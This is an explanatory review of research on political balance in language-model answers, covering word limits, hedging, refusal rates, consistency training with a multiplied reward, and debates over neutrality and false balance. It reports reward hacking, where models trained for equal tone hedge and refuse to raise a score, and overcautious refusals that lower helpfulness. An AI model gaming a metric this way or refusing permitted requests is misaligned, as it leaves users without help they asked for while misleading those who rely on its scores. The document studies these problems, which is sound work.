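No one seems to have published an experiment that puts the same political questions to models at several word limits and counts the sides in each answer. The rerun of the *Post* test comes closest, because one step removed only the 30-word limit. Removing the whole system prompt reduced left-only answers, and removing the word limit accounted for most of that drop for Claude Opus 4.8 but less than half for GPT-5.5.

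A very tight limit can therefore make answers more one-sided, but instructions that don't set a length can have an even larger effect. Removing the instructions in a different order might have divided the effect differently, and the test can't show whether balance returns at 60 words or only at 300.

The *Post* took its questions from the study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall. According to the newspaper's own account of the test, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026), the earlier researchers used the same prompt but asked for longer answers. Their respondents still thought nearly all the models leaned left. Longer answers evidently don't remove a perceived slant, but the two tests used different models and measured different things, so comparing them can't show the effect of length alone.

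*Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) found that requests for help with writing consistently led to more polarized answers than other requests did. An experiment that shortened answers by asking for slogans or headlines would therefore change both the length of the answer and the kind of request.

Giving a model more room to answer can even increase its slant. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) measured how far a model's political stance moved when the question took one side's premises for granted. Across models, the shift ranged from 1.02 to 2.21 points in open text and from 0.37 to 1.26 points in multiple-choice answers. One model, Qwen 3.6 27B, moved further in multiple choice. The formats differ in more than length, since a multiple-choice question restricts which positions the model can take.

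A length penalty during training could have different effects from a word limit in the prompt, because the model would learn which content to drop. Lamparth and colleagues found that a heavy penalty made a small model overconfident, but they didn't measure political balance.

### Long answers with little content

An answer can also be long and say little. *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026) tested an instruction to avoid definitive claims and use words like "may" and "might", as a company's lawyers might ask of a chatbot. The instruction set no limit on length, yet measured quality fell by about 26% in both a Llama and a Qwen model. The paper suggests that tuning had tied the models' factual knowledge to an assertive style. Some of the drop could come from scoring that penalized the hedging itself.

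Tests of even-handedness can miss this problem. In an appendix to its test, Anthropic compared its Claude grader with GPT-5 on 250 prompts. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer said only that the issue was complex and that people disagreed. Claude failed such pairs. The graders' results differed most for Llama 4, so its score of 66% depends more than the other models' scores on which grader is used.

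Refusals can also complicate the scores, because a model that refuses both requests in a pair treats them equally. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B on politically slanted articles and tried to keep them even-handed. The version they hadn't trained scored highest, at 82%, but also refused most often, about 9% of the time. Their best trained version scored 65% and refused 0.5% of the time. Refusals this rare can't explain most of the gap, and the untrained version had also never seen the slanted articles.

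### Equal tone and real help

In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) score an answer's tone separately from how much it helps. They begin with answers that sound neutral on their own but treat matched topics differently. In their example, GPT-5.5 wrote a strong critique of Christianity under ten headings, from the cover-up of sexual abuse to political authoritarianism. Given the same request about Islam, it declined to write a "blanket attack on Islam or any religion" and offered five narrower criticisms, which blamed certain laws, governments and extremist movements instead of the religion itself.

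Either answer might look reasonable on its own. Readers can see the difference by comparing the two, but ordinary users rarely do.

The test uses 50 pairs of subjects, such as socialism and capitalism, or Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan. The researchers asked the model to explain how good, bad, right and wrong each subject is, using five wordings for each question, which gives 1,000 pairs of prompts. One score, Sentiment Consistency, covers tone. A judge model checks both answers together for 38 techniques that could favour one side, such as calling an issue complex only when a clear conclusion would be inconvenient for that side.

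For the other score, Helpfulness Consistency, the judge rates each answer separately on how directly and fully it does what the user asked. Despite its name, this score is an average and doesn't compare the two sides, so a model that fully helped one side and refused the other could score about the same as a model that half-helped both.

A model can score well on equal tone by being equally unhelpful to everyone. Phan and colleagues report that rewarding equal tone alone pushes a model to hedge, refuse and list both sides even when the user asked for only one. This is reward hacking, because the score rises without the answers getting better. Rewarding helpfulness alone instead leads the model to adopt whatever slant the prompt suggests.

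Claude 3 Opus, an older model, is an example of uniform caution. It had the highest tone score of any commercial model in the study (48.6%) and the lowest help score (24.4%).

### Why the reward multiplies the scores

The researchers trained Qwen3-14B with GRPO on about 1,000 prompts. Half asked how good or bad a political position, policy or figure was. The reward for answers to these prompts depended only on helpfulness, and ranged from −4 for the least helpful answers, such as refusals, to 2 for direct and thoughtful ones.

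The other half simply asked the model to tell the user about a topic. For each topic, Gemini 3.1 Pro had written one answer with a subtle left-wing slant and another with a subtle right-wing slant. A judge placed the new answer on a five-step scale between them. An answer in the middle earned 4 points, one a step to either side earned 2, and one at either end earned 1. The judge also gave 0 points for a broken answer, 1 for fence-sitting and 3 for real substance. The reward was:

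reward = tone points × help points

The last column of this table shows what the reward would be if the researchers had added the points instead.

| Answer | Tone points | Help points | Multiplied | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centred but broken | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Centred, fence-sitting | 4 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Substantive, strong slant | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Substantive, slight slant | 2 | 3 | 6 | 5 |
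| Centred and substantive | 4 | 3 | 12 | 7 |

With addition, a fence-sitting answer would score the same as a substantive one with a slight slant, and even a broken answer would get 4 points, instead of the zero it gets with multiplication. With multiplication, removing a slight slant also adds 6 points to a substantive answer but only 2 to a fence-sitting one, so the model gains most from balance when its answer is also useful.

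Even with multiplication, a fence-sitting answer gets a higher reward than a substantive one with a strong slant, so the model still has some reason to hedge. The prompts that reward only helpfulness weaken that incentive, because hedging lowers the reward on them.

### How much the scores improved

Training nearly tripled Qwen's tone score and almost doubled its help score. GPT-5.5 judged all the answers in this table.

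| Model | Equal tone | Help |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 with a neutrality prompt | 50.8% | 52.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |

Adding the even-handedness instructions from Anthropic's public system prompt raised Claude's tone score by 11.5 points but lowered its help score by 11.9. Many fully helpful answers became only partly helpful, which a developer who measured only tone would have missed.

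Qwen's gains carried over to Anthropic's test of even-handedness, where its score rose from 82% to 98% and its refusals fell from 4% to zero. It became more helpful without dropping the other side's arguments, and mentioned opposing views in 43% of answers, up from 39%.

However, AI judges scored the answers, Gemini 3.1 Pro during training and GPT-5.5 for the main results. The trained model also had the best average score under three other judges, but its tone score ranged from 45% to 61.5% depending on the judge. Because every judge worked from the same ideas about bias, their agreement doesn't show that liberal and conservative readers would agree with them. One of the five test wordings was also almost identical to the training prompts, which gave Qwen practice that the commercial models may not have had.

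The help score depends on an assumption about what the user wants. Claude Opus 4.7 scored about 90% when told to argue a position or give evidence for it, but only 39% when asked to "tell me how" good or bad something was. Someone who types "Tell me how bad capitalism is" may want the case against capitalism, or may want to know whether it's bad at all. In the second case, adding the other side is helpful and the score is too low. The test doesn't include neutral questions, such as whether the government should raise the minimum wage, where giving both sides is a more natural way to help.

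The reward also treats the midpoint between two slanted answers as ideal. Phan and colleagues note that the midpoint isn't necessarily the position most people would agree on. It also isn't necessarily where the evidence points. They removed purely scientific disputes from the training topics, which reduces this problem but leaves topics that mix politics and evidence.

### The dispute over balance

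Fisher and colleagues argue that no method can make a model fully neutral. Moderate views are also a political position, and declining to take a side tends to help whichever side is already stronger. Training data and raters introduce biases of their own. A model that is neutral on average can still give a slanted answer, because its output is partly random.

Even avoiding the question may not help. A model asked what share of the budget should go to schools could reply that schools serve children between 5 and 18, which is safe but useless. If it stated the current share instead, some readers might take that as an endorsement of it.

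Fisher and colleagues still think developers should aim for neutrality, because a model can be partly neutral. They describe eight ways to approximate it. In a single answer, a model can refuse, avoid the question, present all reasonable views, or take a side and label the bias. A system can treat all users alike, reflect each user's politics, or disclose its leanings. The eighth is to have many models with different leanings, so that users can choose among them.

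These approaches conflict. For example, a model that reflects each user's politics will give different answers to people who ask the same question. But if answers can be more or less neutral, the fact that none can be perfectly neutral is a weak argument for openly one-sided ones.

Other critics say balance can be the wrong goal. Ceren Budak, a University of Michigan professor whom Schaul interviewed, said neutrality is only one of the values people care about and was more concerned about harm to vulnerable groups. Someone who thinks military conquest is plainly wrong would say that Gemini, in the *Post* test, made it seem respectable by including the case for it. When the evidence strongly favors one side, two equal paragraphs can also mislead readers about the facts.

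Andrew Hall, a researcher on the study the *Post* used, defends balance by arguing that a chatbot can simply state the speed of light, but most political questions require people to add their values to the facts. He also said that people preferred neutral answers even over answers that matched their party.

The evidence for that preference is mixed. In PARETO, people approved of their own side's argument slightly more than of the balanced answer. Both studies still support the narrower claim that neutral answers appeal to people across the political divide. According to the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *New data on the political slant of AI models* (2025), that study's topics tended to involve value-laden trade-offs, so it provides little evidence about whether people trust a model that balances factual questions.

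The minimum wage debate involves both facts and values. How an increase affects employment is a factual question, though economists may disagree about it. Whether higher pay for some workers is worth fewer jobs for others is a question of values. A useful answer would say how strong the evidence is for each effect before setting out the disagreement over values. This is longer but more informative than writing that some economists argue one thing and others argue another.

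### Whether models give false balance on settled science

Cheon (2026), in *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, tested whether sceptical users could push models into treating settled science as an open debate. Cheon collected 135,000 answers about climate change, vaccine safety and evolution from small models in the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. The user's tone varied from neutral to strongly sceptical. Cheon counted phrases that asserted the scientific consensus, hedged it or presented two sides, and had a judge grade each answer for false balance.

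The judge's scores for false balance stayed close to the minimum for all three models, however sceptical the user was. On climate change, Llama used nearly three times as many phrases asserting the consensus when the user was strongly sceptical. Qwen asserted it somewhat more often but in a softer tone, and Mistral barely changed.

Mistral may have held firm only because it didn't detect the user's doubt well. A simple classifier using the models' internal activations could distinguish neutral prompts from sceptical ones perfectly for Llama and Qwen, but with only 72% accuracy for Mistral.

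There were exceptions. When the user was sceptical, Llama rebutted vaccine myths slightly less strongly but climate myths more strongly. Over five rounds of growing pressure about climate change, it stated established facts less firmly but corrected myths more firmly, so its average score barely changed. Stating facts less firmly could also mislead a user, even though it isn't false balance.

These results come from questions about well-known scientific topics and may not apply to the larger models most people use. Fisher and colleagues tested two larger models from 2024 on 48 questions based on the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They thought a model should answer these questions directly, and GPT-4o did so 65% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several views in 69% of its answers and avoided the question in another 17%. GPT-4o also labelled the answers, and its labels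 matched human judgments 75% of the time on a small sample from all the question types. The questions concern rights rather than scientific facts, so Claude's answers that presented several views are false balance only if one regards those rights as settled.
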